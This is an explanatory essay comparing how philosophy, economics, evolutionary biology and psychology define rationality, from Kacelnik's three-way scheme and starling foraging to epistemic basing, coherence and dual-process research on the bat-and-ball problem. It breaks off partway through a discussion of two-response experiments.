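# What counts as rational: the competing definitions of philosophy, psychology, economics and evolutionary biology

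## Three meanings of "rational"

Rationality is a standard for judging beliefs, choices and behaviour, and disciplines disagree about what the standard is. Philosophers and many psychologists call a belief or an action rational when appropriate reasoning led to it. Economists call choices rational when they are consistent with one another. Evolutionary biologists seldom use the word, and those who do mean that an animal behaves so as to maximise its fitness, roughly its success in passing on its genes. Alex Kacelnik, a zoologist at Oxford, set out this division in his 2006 book chapter "Meanings of rationality". Writers on animal minds still use it, sometimes to argue against it.

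An experiment on starlings shows how the same behaviour can be rational in one sense and not in another. Each captive bird could move between two patches of food. A patch ran down while the bird fed there and refilled when it visited the other, so the bird got the most food per minute by alternating on a particular schedule. The researchers worked out that schedule from the marginal value theorem, a result in foraging theory which holds that a forager does best to leave a patch once the yield there drops to the average rate it can get overall. When the aviary next to one patch was empty, the birds used both patches equally and the theorem predicted their behaviour well. When that aviary held a group of starlings, the birds fed more slowly at the patch beside the group and faster at the solitary one. Their overall rate of gain fell by about 24% because they changed pace, since the best available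 schedule was the same as before. The theorem still predicted well how they exploited each patch, provided the researchers put the birds' new feeding speeds into it.

To decide whether these birds were rational, a philosopher would want to know how they came to linger near the group. The feeding records cannot show this, because a bird that weighed food against company could leave the same record as one merely distracted by its neighbours.

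An economist would look for contradictions among the choices. Giving up food for company is not a contradiction, and people often make similar trades. A bird's choices would be contradictory if its preference between two patches reversed when nothing about those patches had changed, but the experiment did not test for that.

A biologist judges whether behavior is rational by its effect on the number of offspring. The birds did badly on energy per minute, but that is only what biologists call a currency, a measurable stand-in for fitness. Staying close to other starlings may bring benefits that a count of food leaves out. It may also be a habit that helps in wild flocks but not in an aviary.

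### Kacelnik's chapter

Kacelnik wrote for *Rational Animals?*, a collection edited by the philosophers Susan Hurley and Matthew Nudds. It brought together philosophers of mind and people who run experiments on crows, parrots, dolphins and apes. In their introduction, *The questions of animal rationality*, Hurley and Nudds (2006) ask how behaviour relates to the processes that explain it, and whether an animal might be rational without reasoning in the classical human way. The word "rational" made discussion between the two groups difficult. A biologist who writes that starlings forage rationally and a philosopher who denies that starlings are rational at all may agree on every fact about starlings. To end such misunderstandings, Kacelnik gave each discipline's notion of rationality its own label.

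PP-rationality is Kacelnik's name for the notion in philosophy and psychology that beliefs or actions are rational when they come from appropriate reasoning. He had tried out the three-way scheme in a Zurich lecture, *The tribulations of Rationality in Philosophy, Economics and Biology* (Kacelnik, 2004), where he took his wording from a philosophical dictionary and then listed the "snags" for a natural scientist. PP-rationality concerns mental entities, which nobody can observe directly. He thought it also excludes too much, because people have no access to the processes that cause their own beliefs. That complaint is only partly fair. In *Rational Choice Behavior*, the behavioural biologist Melissa Bateson (2010) avoids it by counting a choice process as rational if the behaviour shows flexible, goal-directed use of information about the world, whether or not the process is conscious. Kacelnik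 himself allowed in the lecture that one might infer reason from action.

In economics, choices are E-rational when they are consistent enough for an observer to describe them as maximising some utility. Utility here means whatever quantity the chooser seems to be maximising, as inferred from the choices themselves. For example, someone who picks cherries over pears and pears over apples should pick cherries over apples.

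B-rationality is the biological notion. Kacelnik admitted that he had to make it up, because biologists had no definition for him to borrow. Bateson points out that "rationality" does not appear in the index of the classic textbook on foraging, published by David Stephens and John Krebs in 1986. On Kacelnik's definition, behaviour is B-rational when it consistently maximises inclusive fitness across a relevant set of circumstances. Inclusive fitness measures reproductive success by an individual's effects on its own offspring and, weighted by relatedness, on its relatives' offspring.

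The phrase about circumstances matters because natural selection favours mechanisms that do well on average in the conditions where they evolved. Evolutionary theory doesn't guarantee that they will do well in any single case. Kacelnik's example was brood parasitism. A small bird that raises a cuckoo's chick makes a ruinous mistake, but the habit of feeding whatever begs in its nest usually helps it reproduce.

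The chapter illustrates B-rationality with starlings that walk or fly to food, E-rationality with hummingbirds choosing among flowers, and PP-rationality with Betty, a tool-using New Caledonian crow. The table compares the three notions.

| | PP-rationality | E-rationality | B-rationality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object of judgement | A belief or action, by the way it came about | A set of choices, taken together | Behaviour across a range of circumstances |
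| Standard | Appropriate reasoning | Consistency, as if maximising some utility | Maximum inclusive fitness |
| What an observer can see | Behaviour (and, in humans, what people say); the reasoning is an inference | The choices themselves | Behaviour and currencies such as energy gain; lifetime fitness only with great effort |
| Possible candidates | Creatures capable of having reasons | Anything that chooses repeatedly, including a firm | Any product of natural selection, including a plant |

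Philosophers object to the bottom row. In *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, Melis and Monsó (2023) complain that the economic notion is broad enough to cover a digestive system, and that the biological notion would make every successful plant rational. The claim that only humans are rational would then be false for an uninteresting reason. This shows that the biological notion does not suit the philosophers' question, but it gives biologists no reason to abandon the notion, and Melis and Monsó do not ask them to.

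### Process and outcome

Bateson suggests that most definitions of rationality describe either the process of choosing, as PP-rationality does, or the outcome, meaning which option the chooser takes. She puts both economics and biology in the second group.

The distinction is older than the study of animal rationality. In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon called behaviour procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation, and said that psychologists usually meant this by "rational". He called behaviour substantively rational when it is suited to achieving given goals under given conditions, which was the economists' concern. He noted that the two fields had little contact. He knew of no American doctoral programme in economics that required students to read the psychology of rational choice, and none in psychology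 that required the economics. In *Rationality as Process and as Product of Thought* (1978), Simon told an audience of economists that their discipline had concentrated on the results of rational choice and neglected the process.

In economics, "outcome" means only the pattern of choices, whereas in biology it means something like how things turn out for the chooser. Melis and Monsó give the case of an addict who organises his life around taking as much of a drug as possible. His choices can be perfectly E-rational even if they are ruining his life, because economists who use "rational" in this sense have no view about what a person should want. Melis and Monsó count this as a defect and think the economic notion needs a theory of which utilities deserve maximising. Economists can reply that they left such a theory out on purpose.

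Simon's substantive rationality is different again, although people often treat it as the economic notion. In his example, a shopper wants the cheapest diet that meets fixed nutritional requirements. Given the prices and requirements, the problem has one right answer, and a shopper who misses it has failed. Someone has to state the goal before anyone can find that answer, whereas with E-rationality the observer starts from the choices and works back to a goal that would fit them.

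Kacelnik's own lecture shows how easily the two are confused. He described a game for real money between two strangers. The first player can stop at once, taking £1.00 and leaving the partner 50p, or trust the partner to carry on. The partner can then stop, taking £1.25 and leaving the first player 80p, or carry on, in which case both can end up with £1.20. A partner who cares only about money will stop, since £1.25 is more than £1.20. A first player who foresees this will stop at once, and both lose the chance of £1.20. In the experiment the partner was a photograph. More than half of the players trusted a partner with a neutral face, and close to 70% trusted a smiling one.

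Kacelnik presented these results as violations of E-rationality, but they are violations only if utility means one's own money. A player who enjoys cooperating, or who thinks most strangers will carry on, can trust every time without contradicting herself. Under the 2006 chapter's definition, which is about consistency, her trust would be a violation only if it clashed with other choices she made.

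B-rationality is the only one of the three notions that specifies in advance what the chooser must maximise. A starling that always traded food for company at the same rate would be E-rational, but it would not be B-rational if company did nothing for its fitness. Melis and Monsó assume that any B-rational animal is also E-rational, but biologists who model natural selection have disputed this.

### Belief and action

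Kacelnik's dictionary definition of PP-rationality concerns beliefs, whereas economists and biologists judge what a creature does. Suppose, to extend an example from Melis and Monsó, that a thirsty gazelle reaches a waterhole, sees no predator and believes the place is safe. Then it hears a rustle in the bushes and runs. If the rustle was only the wind, the gazelle's new belief that a predator was near was false, and it missed a drink by running. The belief was still a reasonable response to the evidence, and a habit of running from rustles may be good for gazelles. Judging the belief requires different information from judging the action, and the two verdicts could differ.

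Some philosophers who are reluctant to credit animals with beliefs are more willing to credit them with reasons for acting. Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, her chapter in the 2006 book, argues that an animal can have reasons for acting in a particular setting without the general conceptual abilities that human thinking involves. She calls these "islands of practical rationality". On her view, a chimpanzee might act for a reason when competing with a rival but be unable to use that reason in other settings. PP-rationality therefore has more and less demanding versions, and much of the disagreement about animals is over which to apply.

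### Irrational and non-rational

A stone that rolls into a river is non-rational, because the standard of rationality does not apply to it. To be irrational, a thing has to be capable of rationality and fall short. In *Paradoxes of Irrationality*, the philosopher Donald Davidson (2004) calls irrationality "a failure within the house of reason" and cites Thomas Hobbes's remark that only man has the privilege of absurdity.

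The distinction between "irrational" and "non-rational" changes how to interpret a failed experiment. If starlings cannot reason, then a starling that wastes a quarter of its intake beside a flock is non-rational in the PP sense. In the economic and biological senses the same bird can be irrational, because it makes choices and natural selection shaped it. In his lecture, Kacelnik wrote of local "B-irrationality (or non-rationality)", as if the two words were interchangeable. "Irrational" fits better, because a bird that feeds a cuckoo falls short of a standard that does apply to it.

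### A standard and a description

Melis and Monsó observe that calling a belief or a choice rational always means that it meets some norm. A norm differs from a description of what people or animals actually do. Knauff and Spohn use this distinction in *The Handbook of Rationality* to divide the field into theories of how people ought to think and theories of how they do think.

In an experiment Simon describes, subjects see a random string of two symbols, 70% of one kind and 30% of the other, and earn a reward for each correct guess about the next symbol. Always guessing the more common symbol is right 70% of the time. Subjects almost never do that. Instead they look for a pattern and guess each symbol about as often as it turns up, which makes them right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The rule "always guess the more common symbol" is therefore false as a description of people,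 but it still holds as a standard, which the subjects fail to meet. Economists have used the theory of the rational chooser in both ways, so whether an experiment refutes it depends on which use is meant.

Biologists mostly do neither. Kacelnik told his Zurich audience that B-rationality was "a better-mannered concept" than its rivals, partly because it is open to empirical test. According to Bateson, however, behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour serves survival and reproduction, assume without testing that animals ultimately maximise inclusive fitness. They test which currency, or more immediate quantity, an animal maximises to get there. For a small bird in winter it might be the chance of surviving the night, and for a worker bee loading up with nectar, the energy gained for each unit spent.

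The reason is partly practical. To learn how one type of flower affects a hummingbird's fitness, a biologist would have to compare the lifetime reproduction of birds that fed on it with that of birds that fed on another type. So when starlings beside a flock give up 24% of their intake, a biologist first looks for a currency that includes the value of company. That is a sensible way to study foraging, but it means a biologist who calls an animal rational may be stating an assumption rather than a finding.

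## Philosophy: believing and acting for good reasons

Two jurors at the same trial learn that the defendant, Mr Mansour, had a motive and had threatened the victim, that several eyewitnesses saw him at the scene, and that his fingerprints were all over the weapon. Both come to believe, correctly, that he is guilty, but one believes it because of the evidence and the other because Mansour looks suspicious. Turri, who gives this example in *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, points out that only the first juror knows that Mansour is guilty.

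The two jurors illustrate the case for judging a belief's rationality by its source. The suspicious juror's belief does not depend on the facts that make it true. If Mansour had been innocent but looked just as shifty, she would still have thought him guilty, whereas her colleague would have heard different evidence and probably reached a different verdict. Someone who knew only that both jurors were right could not tell which to trust at the next trial.

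### Having a reason and using it

The suspicious juror has good reasons too, since she heard the same testimony as her colleague and could have used it. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, say that a belief is propositionally justified for someone who has good reasons for it, and doxastically justified if she also holds it because of those reasons. They call the link between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it the basing relation.

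This link is hard to define, because a thought can cause a belief without being anyone's reason for it. The obvious definition is therefore too broad. It says that the reason causes the belief, or holds it in place as a rope holds up a hanging plant, an image from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*. In an example of Alvin Plantinga's, a man suddenly sees Sylvia, gets rattled, drops his tea and scalds his leg. His belief that he sees Sylvia helps cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it is not one of his grounds for that belief.

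Philosophers have proposed several repairs. Ru Ye adds that the reason must cause the belief because the person takes it to support the belief. This excludes the Sylvia case, since nobody takes the sight of her as evidence of a sore leg. Turri instead requires that the way the reason causes the belief display one of the person's cognitive habits, such as taking experience at face value or following a familiar pattern of inference. According to Bondy's *Epistemic basing relation* (2017), the main rival to the causal view is the doxastic account. On this account, a belief rests on a reason if the reason seems to the person to be a good one.

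Keith Lehrer devised a case that favours the doxastic account. A lawyer's client has committed seven murders, and everyone believes he committed an eighth. The lawyer trusts fortune-telling cards, which indicate that the client is innocent of the eighth. He then finds a complicated argument for the same conclusion and sees that it is sound. But the crimes are so horrible that the argument alone could not overcome his wish to believe that the killer has been found, and only the cards keep him convinced. Lehrer thought the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge, although it does not cause his belief. Alvin Goldman disagreed, holding that the lawyer is not justified in his belief if it rests on the cards alone. Goldman's verdict fits better with the jurors, since a lawyer who would change his mind if the cards came out differently is not much better placed than a juror who goes by faces.

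A belief can also rest on a bad reason. *Epistemic Reasons II* describes Bobby, who believes he will be reunited with an old friend because he read it in a fortune cookie, and Jessie, who has some groundless beliefs caused by a brain lesion. Bobby has a poor reason for his belief, whereas the lesion explains why Jessie has her beliefs but is not her reason for having them. In the terms of the previous section, Bobby's belief is irrational, while Jessie's beliefs look more like non-rational events that happened to her.

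Basing a belief on good reasons is not enough either. Turri imagines another juror on the Mansour case who reasons from the motive, the threat, the eyewitnesses and the fingerprints, but who accepts that these point to guilt only because of a tea-leaf reading. In another example, two sports fans know that the Spurs will win if they play the Pistons, and that they will play the Pistons. Both conclude that the Spurs will win. One makes the ordinary inference, while the other follows a rule that would license any conclusion and happens to reach this one. Turri compares the second fan to a carpenter who has fine tools and timber but builds the deck badly. So philosophers who judge a belief by its source have to look at how the person used her reasons, as well as which reasons she used.

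### Responding correctly to reasons

Many philosophers hold that rationality is responding correctly to reasons, where a reason is whatever counts in favour of a belief or an action. In *The Importance of Being Rational* (2018), Errol Lord defends a version of this view in which a person is rational when they respond correctly to the reasons they possess. On his account, a person possesses a reason when they are in a position to know a fact and to use it as a reason.

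The restriction to reasons that a person possesses exists because nobody knows everything. *Which Reasons?* (Fogal and Worsnip, 2021) illustrates this with two versions of an example from Bernard Williams. In one, a man orders a gin and tonic, and the barman hands him a glass of petrol that looks and smells like gin and tonic. In the other, the glass is in a mechanic's garage and reeks of petrol, but the man still believes it is gin and tonic. If reasons depended only on the facts, he would have strong reason to refuse the drink in both cases, and if they depended only on his beliefs, he would have strong reason to drink it in both. Only a notion of reasons that depends on his evidence explains why drinking would be a reasonable mistake in the bar but foolish in the garage.

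Kiesewetter, in *Rationality as reasons-responsiveness*, supports the restriction with an argument about risk. Suppose a woman has promised to do either A or B. She knows that one of them would kill an innocent person, but not which. She can also do C, which breaks the promise and kills nobody. Suppose killing counts as −10 and breaking the promise as −1. If her reasons depend on all the facts, the harmless option out of A and B scores 0 and beats C, so her reasons require her not to do C. If they depend on what she knows, A and B each have an even chance of scoring −10, an average of −5, while C is certain to score −1. C is the only responsible choice, and a theory on which her reasons forbid it because of a fact she cannot know gives terrible guidance.

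Broome, in *Reasons and rationality*, thinks the whole approach fails. He argues that rationality is a property of a person's mind, so a person whose mind is the same in two situations must be equally rational in both. How well she complies with her reasons also depends on the world outside. Imagine a homeowner who has good reason to insure her house and buys a policy after glancing through the contract. In one situation she is now insured. In the other, a clause she did not read makes the policy invalid because her roof is cedar. She never makes a claim, so she never finds out. She has done what her reasons required only in the first situation, but she is equally rational in both.

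Kiesewetter replies that the theory could cover only reasons for mental states, such as intending to insure the house, and leave out reasons for outward acts. But some reasons for mental states are themselves facts in the world. Suppose two detectives with identical minds are hunting a murderer in the woods. Each seems to see someone disappear behind a tree, but only one of them really does. Her glimpse is a reason that the other detective lacks. Kiesewetter answers that both detectives also have a reason in the way things appear to them, and that this reason supports the same belief for both. Broome is unpersuaded by defences of this sort because they make what a person ought to do depend entirely on her mind, which he thinks goes against common sense. Both philosophers think the homeowner is rational and would say the same of the deceived detective, but they disagree about whether reasons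 can explain why.

### Coherence

Broome's own view starts from the history of the word. The *Oxford English Dictionary* first records "rational" in 1398, and for about two hundred years English speakers applied it only to things that could have the faculty of reason, such as people, souls and minds. He thinks other uses derive from that one. A city plan, for example, is rational if rational people could have designed it. On his view, a rational mind must above all be coherent. Its owner does not hold contradictory beliefs, intends the means to her ends, and intends to do whatever she believes she ought to do. The word's history helps to explain why philosophers hear "rational plant" as a mistake, though it cannot show that biologists are wrong to use the word differently.

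Whether coherence is enough for rationality depends on how one judges two brothers in Fogal and Worsnip's paper. Tom believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly, but also that he cannot fly, having tried several times. Tim shares the first two beliefs but believes that he can fly. Tim's beliefs are coherent, since the belief that he can fly follows from the other two, while Tom's contradict one another. But two of Tim's beliefs go against his evidence, and only one of Tom's does.

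Tim is the more rational brother if rationality is coherence, and Tom is if it is responding to reasons. Fogal and Worsnip conclude that there are two kinds of rationality, which they call structural rationality (coherence) and substantive rationality (responsiveness to reasons). Broome would rather use "rationality" only for coherence. He argues that nobody would call it rational to turn left when one firmly believes, on strong but misleading evidence, that one ought to turn right. This is a good objection to a theory of reasons based on the facts alone, but not to one based on evidence, on which one should also turn right. It also does not help with Tim's case, because his evidence is not misleading.

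Other philosophers try to do without a separate standard of coherence. They argue, as Kiesewetter and Worsnip explain in *Structural Rationality*, that nobody's evidence could support both a belief and its opposite, so anyone who contradicts herself must have gone against her evidence. This works for Tom, but it fails where a person's reasons permit more than one option. Suppose someone has good enough reason to go to the supermarket but no obligation to, and knows she would have to cycle there. She may intend to go, and she may lack the intention to cycle, but doing both together is incoherent. Coherence can also be too strict a standard. An author who believes every claim in her book, but admits in the preface that it surely contains a mistake somewhere, has inconsistent beliefs and yet does not seem irrational.

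The philosopher Niko Kolodny has also asked what reason anyone has to be coherent as such. According to Kiesewetter and Worsnip's survey *Structural Rationality*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no existing answer has escaped serious objections. Worsnip's own answer, as Way (2022) describes it in a review of *Fitting Things Together*, is that incoherence gives people a reason to rule out certain combinations before they start weighing the merits. For example, someone thinking about a conference in Auckland does not consider going there without flying. Way suspects a simpler explanation, that she can't get there any other way.

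Coherence matters for comparing disciplines because one can assess it without knowing how a person formed her beliefs. Most authors who write about structural rationality take its requirements to apply to states of mind at a given time, not to processes. (Wishful thinking is an exception, since the fault lies in how the person formed the belief.) Kiesewetter and Worsnip's list of incoherent states even includes preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, which is a standard violation of E-rationality. So Kacelnik's PP-rationality, with its emphasis on appropriate reasoning, describes only part of what philosophers mean by rationality.

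### False beliefs and other people's evidence

The suspicious juror has a true belief that is not rational. A false belief can also be rational. Kacelnik's example is what Aristotle's contemporaries could have believed about the origin of giraffes. The Greek name for the giraffe combines the words for camel and leopard, and some ancient writers wrongly took the animal for a cross between the two. But anyone could see that a horse and a donkey produce a mule, and Aristotle passed on the story that in the dry parts of Africa animals of different species met at the few springs and mated there. For someone who knew this but nothing about genetics or evolution, a hybrid was a sensible guess. A zoologist who believed it today would be ignoring a great deal of evidence.

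Most epistemologists accept that a justified belief can be false, a position called fallibilism. The usual argument is that people's evidence rarely rules out every way they could be wrong. Rebus Community's open textbook *Epistemic Justification* gives the example of Jane, who believes there is a tree in front of her because she seems to see one. A realistic enough hallucination would look the same to her.

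Kacelnik argued that if what counts as an appropriate reason depends on time and place, the same belief can be rational in one culture and irrational in another, leaving natural scientists no fixed standard to apply. Philosophers can reply that the evidence changed between Aristotle's day and ours while the standard stayed the same. Likewise, in the petrol example, the same principle makes it rational for the man in the bar to drink and for the man in the garage to refrain.

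This reply works for giraffes, but less obviously for someone whose whole community consults tea leaves and who has heard from everyone she trusts that the method works. In *The Evolution of Knowledge*, Papineau firmly rejects making rationality relative to what people find natural. Even if human beings were built to think a conjunction more probable than either of its parts, he suggests, they would be mistaken to think so. If he is right, agreement within a culture cannot make a way of reasoning rational, though it may excuse the people who use it. Someone who thinks that testimony from trusted people is evidence could say instead that the tea-leaf reader is rational but misinformed. Kacelnik therefore has a point, because philosophers who reject relativism can still disagree about particular cases, and a biologist who wants a definition to use in the field will not find one here.

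### Reasoning that nobody can report

Kacelnik also objects that reasoning is often hidden even from the person who does it. A chess master can find a strong move without being able to say how. If rationality requires good reasoning, it is hard to see how the master or anyone watching could tell whether the move was rational.

The force of this depends on which account of basing is correct. Some philosophers identify the basis of a belief by what the person would say in its defence if asked. On that view, a master who cannot state his reasons may not count as believing for good reasons. The causal account does not require him to say anything, and some of its defenders allow that a subliminal reason can be the basis of a belief. Forgotten reasons are a similar case. Most people are justified in believing that tigers are native to Asia, although they cannot remember where they learned it.

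Behaviour can also be evidence of what causes a belief. Kevin McCain proposes that a belief is based on a reason only if changing the reason would, other things equal, change the belief. An observer can test this with the chess master by moving an enemy bishop to different squares and seeing whether he still likes the move. If he rejects it whenever the change makes it a blunder, and keeps it when the change is irrelevant, that is good evidence that the bishop's position was among his reasons, whether or not he can say so.

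But a thermostat is also sensitive to changes in its surroundings, so something else must distinguish the master from it. Ye's and Turri's additions to the causal account are two candidates. Ye would require the master to believe, at some level, that the bishop's position supports the move, which brings back a mental state that an observer can only infer. Turri would require the choice to display a cognitive habit, and the master plainly acquired many through years of practice. The less reflection an account requires, the easier it is to apply to a silent chess player and, for the same reason, to an animal.

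### Judging methods by their results

According to *Rationality Disputes* (2008), most epistemologists see rational ways of forming beliefs as in some sense proper means of reaching the truth. The argument about which of the jurors to trust next time also relied on this connection. An essay on OUPblog, Oxford University Press's blog, argues that a belief has to fit the outside world to be right, but only what goes on in the mind can guide it directly, so rationality is the means by which people try to get things right.

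Reliabilists go further and define the quality of a method of reasoning by its results. Papineau proposes that a method is rational to the extent that it yields true beliefs, a notion he calls consequentialist. In one of his examples, a form of cancer affects 1% of people, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, 10 have the cancer and test positive, and so do 99 of the 990 who don't have it. The method "believe you have cancer if the test is positive" is therefore right 10 times in 109, or about 9% of the time. Experiments suggest that this inference feels very natural, but on Papineau's view it is a bad way to reason.

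Reliabilism still concerns processes, because it rates the method rather than the single belief. A belief produced by a reliable method is rational even if it is false. But reliabilism rates methods by their results, which puts it closer to B-rationality than to Broome's view. Papineau also accepts that people want more than truth. They want beliefs about things that matter to them, and they want to form them without too much time and effort. A man who spends a month counting the blades of grass in his garden learns how many there are, but he has wasted his time. Papineau calls him rational only in the narrow, epistemic sense, and has a wider notion for methods that best balance truth, importance, and time and effort.

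The standard objection to reliabilism is a case of total deception. Suppose someone reasons exactly as the careful juror does, but a demon has made everything she sees and hears an illusion. Nearly all her beliefs are false, so her methods are unreliable, and the simplest kind of reliabilist must call her irrational. Many philosophers find that absurd, since she has made no mistake that the juror did not make. Judging by source and judging by results disagree most sharply in this case, and Papineau does not try to answer the objection.

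Accuracy-based epistemology focuses more on results, because its subject is the beliefs themselves. Wedgwood's *Epistemic Teleology* explores the view that every norm for belief comes from the value of believing what is true. Others apply this idea to degrees of confidence, scoring them by their distance from the truth. A common penalty is the squared difference between a person's confidence and the truth, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who is 70% confident of rain gets a penalty of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it stays dry.

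This scoring gives an argument for coherence. Suppose a forecaster is 80% confident that it will rain and 40% confident that it won't, which adds up to more than 100%. If it rains, her penalties total 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. If it stays dry, they total 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.00. Had she been 70% confident of rain and 30% confident of dry weather, the totals would have been 0.18 and 0.98. The coherent figures have a lower penalty either way. With this kind of penalty, whenever degrees of confidence break the rules of probability, some set that obeys the rules is certain to be closer to the truth. This at least partly answers Kolodny, because it gives anyone who cares about truth a reason to be coherent.

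Scores of this kind don't depend on where the confidence came from. If the suspicious juror and her colleague are both 95% sure that Mansour is guilty, they get the same tiny penalty. Defenders of the approach can take evidence into consideration by asking which degree of confidence a person should have expected to be most accurate, given what she had heard in court. To answer that, they need an account of what the testimony supported.

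## Psychology: deliberation, error detection and what counts as an error

Psychologists have to find out how real people reach their judgments, whereas a philosopher who invents a juror can state how she reached her verdict. One method is to set problems with a known answer and vary how much time and attention people can give them. Experiments by the psychologist Wim De Neys and others have undermined an assumption many psychologists once made, that a right answer to a tricky problem showed that someone had stopped to think and a wrong one showed that they hadn't. Psychologists also disagree about which answers are wrong.

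### Two misleading problems

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1.00, so 2x + 1.00 = 1.10 and x = 0.05, or 5 cents.

Most educated adults solved harder equations at school than the one in the bat-and-ball problem. Raoelison and De Neys (2019) argue in *Do we de-bias ourselves?* that people get it wrong because $1.10 splits naturally into a dollar and ten cents, which leads them to overlook the words "more than".

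The second problem comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists whose "heuristics and biases" research dominated the field from the 1970s. They described a woman called Linda who sounds very much like a feminist and not at all like a bank teller. Most people judged it more probable that Linda is a feminist and a bank teller than that she is a bank teller.

Whatever Linda is like, she cannot be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. Suppose 1,000 women fit her description, 20 of them are bank tellers, and 15 of those 20 are feminists. The chance that Linda is a bank teller is then 2%, and the chance that she is a feminist bank teller is 1.5%. If all 20 tellers were feminists, the two chances would be equal, but the second could never be larger. In general, the probability of A is the probability of "A and B" plus the probability of "A and not B",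 which cannot be negative. Psychologists call the mistake the conjunction fallacy. Knowing the rule does not remove the temptation. Pothos and Pleskac (2022), in *Rethinking Rationality*, quote the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who knew the right answer but felt "a little homunculus in my head" shouting that Linda couldn't be just a bank teller.

### Intuition, conflict and override

Dual-process theories explain both mistakes by dividing thought into two kinds, one fast and effortless, the other slow and attention-demanding. Kahneman popularised the names System 1 and System 2 for them. In the standard version, someone who solves the bat-and-ball problem first thinks of "10 cents", then notices that this clashes with something she knows, for instance that the two prices have to differ by a dollar, and finally holds back that answer and works out another. Psychologists call this the default-interventionist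 model, because the intuitive answer stands by default unless deliberation intervenes.

The model also covers a third kind of problem, the base-rate problem, which researchers use a great deal. *Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm* gives the example of Jo, who is picked at random from a group of 995 nurses and five doctors. Jo lives in a luxury villa, speaks well and cares about career development. People tend to answer that Jo is a doctor because they go by the stereotype and neglect the base rate, the proportion of doctors in the group. On the default-interventionist account, they do so because deliberation uses working memory, which people prefer to save. In a passage quoted in the essay *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, Kahneman draws a similar conclusion from the bat-and-ball problem, that many people put too much faith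 in their intuitions and find mental effort mildly unpleasant.

The psychologist Keith Stanovich used the three steps to sort mistakes by their cause. A person may answer 10 cents without noticing any conflict. She may notice that something is off but fail to override her first answer, because she is tired or the answer is too attractive. Or she may never have learned the rule that the problem requires, so nothing conflicts with her intuition. Stanovich calls learned rules and procedures "mindware". People can also know a rule well or badly, and *Acquired Knowledge and Bias Susceptibility* (Burič, 2023) examines a model in which people who have practised a rule until it is automatic detect the conflict very easily.

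These causes affect how we judge the person as well as how we might help her. Stanovich treats missing mindware as a source of irrational answers. A philosopher who ties rationality to the reasons a person possesses could be more lenient, since someone who has never learned the rules of probability is not ignoring a reason she could have used. A person who senses the conflict and still answers 10 cents is harder to excuse.

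Experimenters can partly separate the causes by using neutral problems, which suggest no stereotype, to check whether people know the rule. If a study contains 996 girls and four boys, and a randomly chosen member is described as "young", nearly everyone who has time to think says that the person is probably a girl. So when the same people answer wrongly about Jo, they probably know the rule but have failed to apply it.

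### Whether people notice their mistakes

Noticing a conflict is harder to observe because people who give a wrong answer seldom mention any doubt, so researchers compare two versions of a problem. In one of Raoelison and De Neys's versions, a building has 340 dogs and cats in total, and there are 300 more dogs than cats. The tempting answer is 40 cats, but the right answer is 20. In the control version, there are simply 300 dogs, so 40 is right. Someone who overlooks "more than" would read both versions as the same problem and should be equally confident in both answers. But people who give the tempting answer are often less confident than people answering the control version, which suggests that they have registered some kind of conflict.

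*Second-guess* (Bago, Raoelison and De Neys, 2019) tested how specific this signal is by asking people to answer the bat-and-ball problem and then guess again. Those who had said 10 cents mostly chose a smaller number the second time. They did not know the answer was 5 cents, but they seem to have had some idea of the direction of their error, since a vague unease would have led some to guess higher and others lower. *Why thinking hard feels bad* (Petrova, 2026) reports research finding that an answer that feels slightly off produces doubt, and that this unpleasant feeling prompts people to start thinking analytically.

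Researchers still dispute what people are detecting. De Neys and his colleagues have often interpreted the drop in confidence as a sign of "logical intuitions", meaning that people sense the relevant principle without working through it. Kosourikhina and Handley (2025), in *Conflict detection with invalid inferences*, challenge this interpretation. One of their examples is "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers". People often accept this argument because its conclusion is true, but it is invalid, as replacing "roses" with "humans" shows. Their subtitle, "All heuristics, no logic", summarises their view of the conflict people detect in such arguments.

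A study of a different error had a similar result. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* (2025) reports that people who made this mistake were less confident than usual, even when they had little chance to deliberate. Whether people avoided the mistake, and how much they doubted their answer when they made it, both tended to depend on how close the wrong name was in meaning to the right one. People could therefore be sensing a poor match between words without using any principle. It is less clear how a poor match would lead people to guess below 10 cents in the bat-and-ball problem, so those results remain the better evidence that people have some grasp of the mathematics they are getting wrong.

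### Whether right answers need deliberation

If intuition produced only the tempting wrong answer, everyone who reached the correct answer would have thought of the wrong one first. Researchers test this with a two-response experiment, in which people give their first hunch and then take as long as they like to give a final answer.

Raoelison and De Neys tried to keep people from deliberating when they first answered each problem. Before the problem appeared, participants saw a grid of nine squares with crosses in four of them, and had to remember the pattern while they answered. They had five seconds, about long enough to read the problem and choose one of four options. They then picked out the pattern they had memorised and saw the problem again, without a deadline or a memory task. The 62 participants went through 50 versions of the bat-and-ball problem with different content, mixed with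 50 control versions and ten simple additions.

Of the 62 participants, 38 (61%) were nearly always wrong, both at first and after thinking, from the first problem to the last. The group as a whole got 97% of the control problems right at first and 99% in the end, so they weren't clicking at random. Ten people (16%) began with wrong answers but suddenly saw the solution, always before the twentieth problem. The other 14 (23%) gave the right final answer from the start.

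The default-interventionist model predicts that those 14 people would first give the tempting answer and then correct it, problem after problem. But five of them were right from the first hunch. The other nine usually corrected themselves on one or two problems, and after that their first answers were right too. The ten who had a sudden insight followed the same pattern, mostly correcting themselves once and then answering correctly within five seconds.

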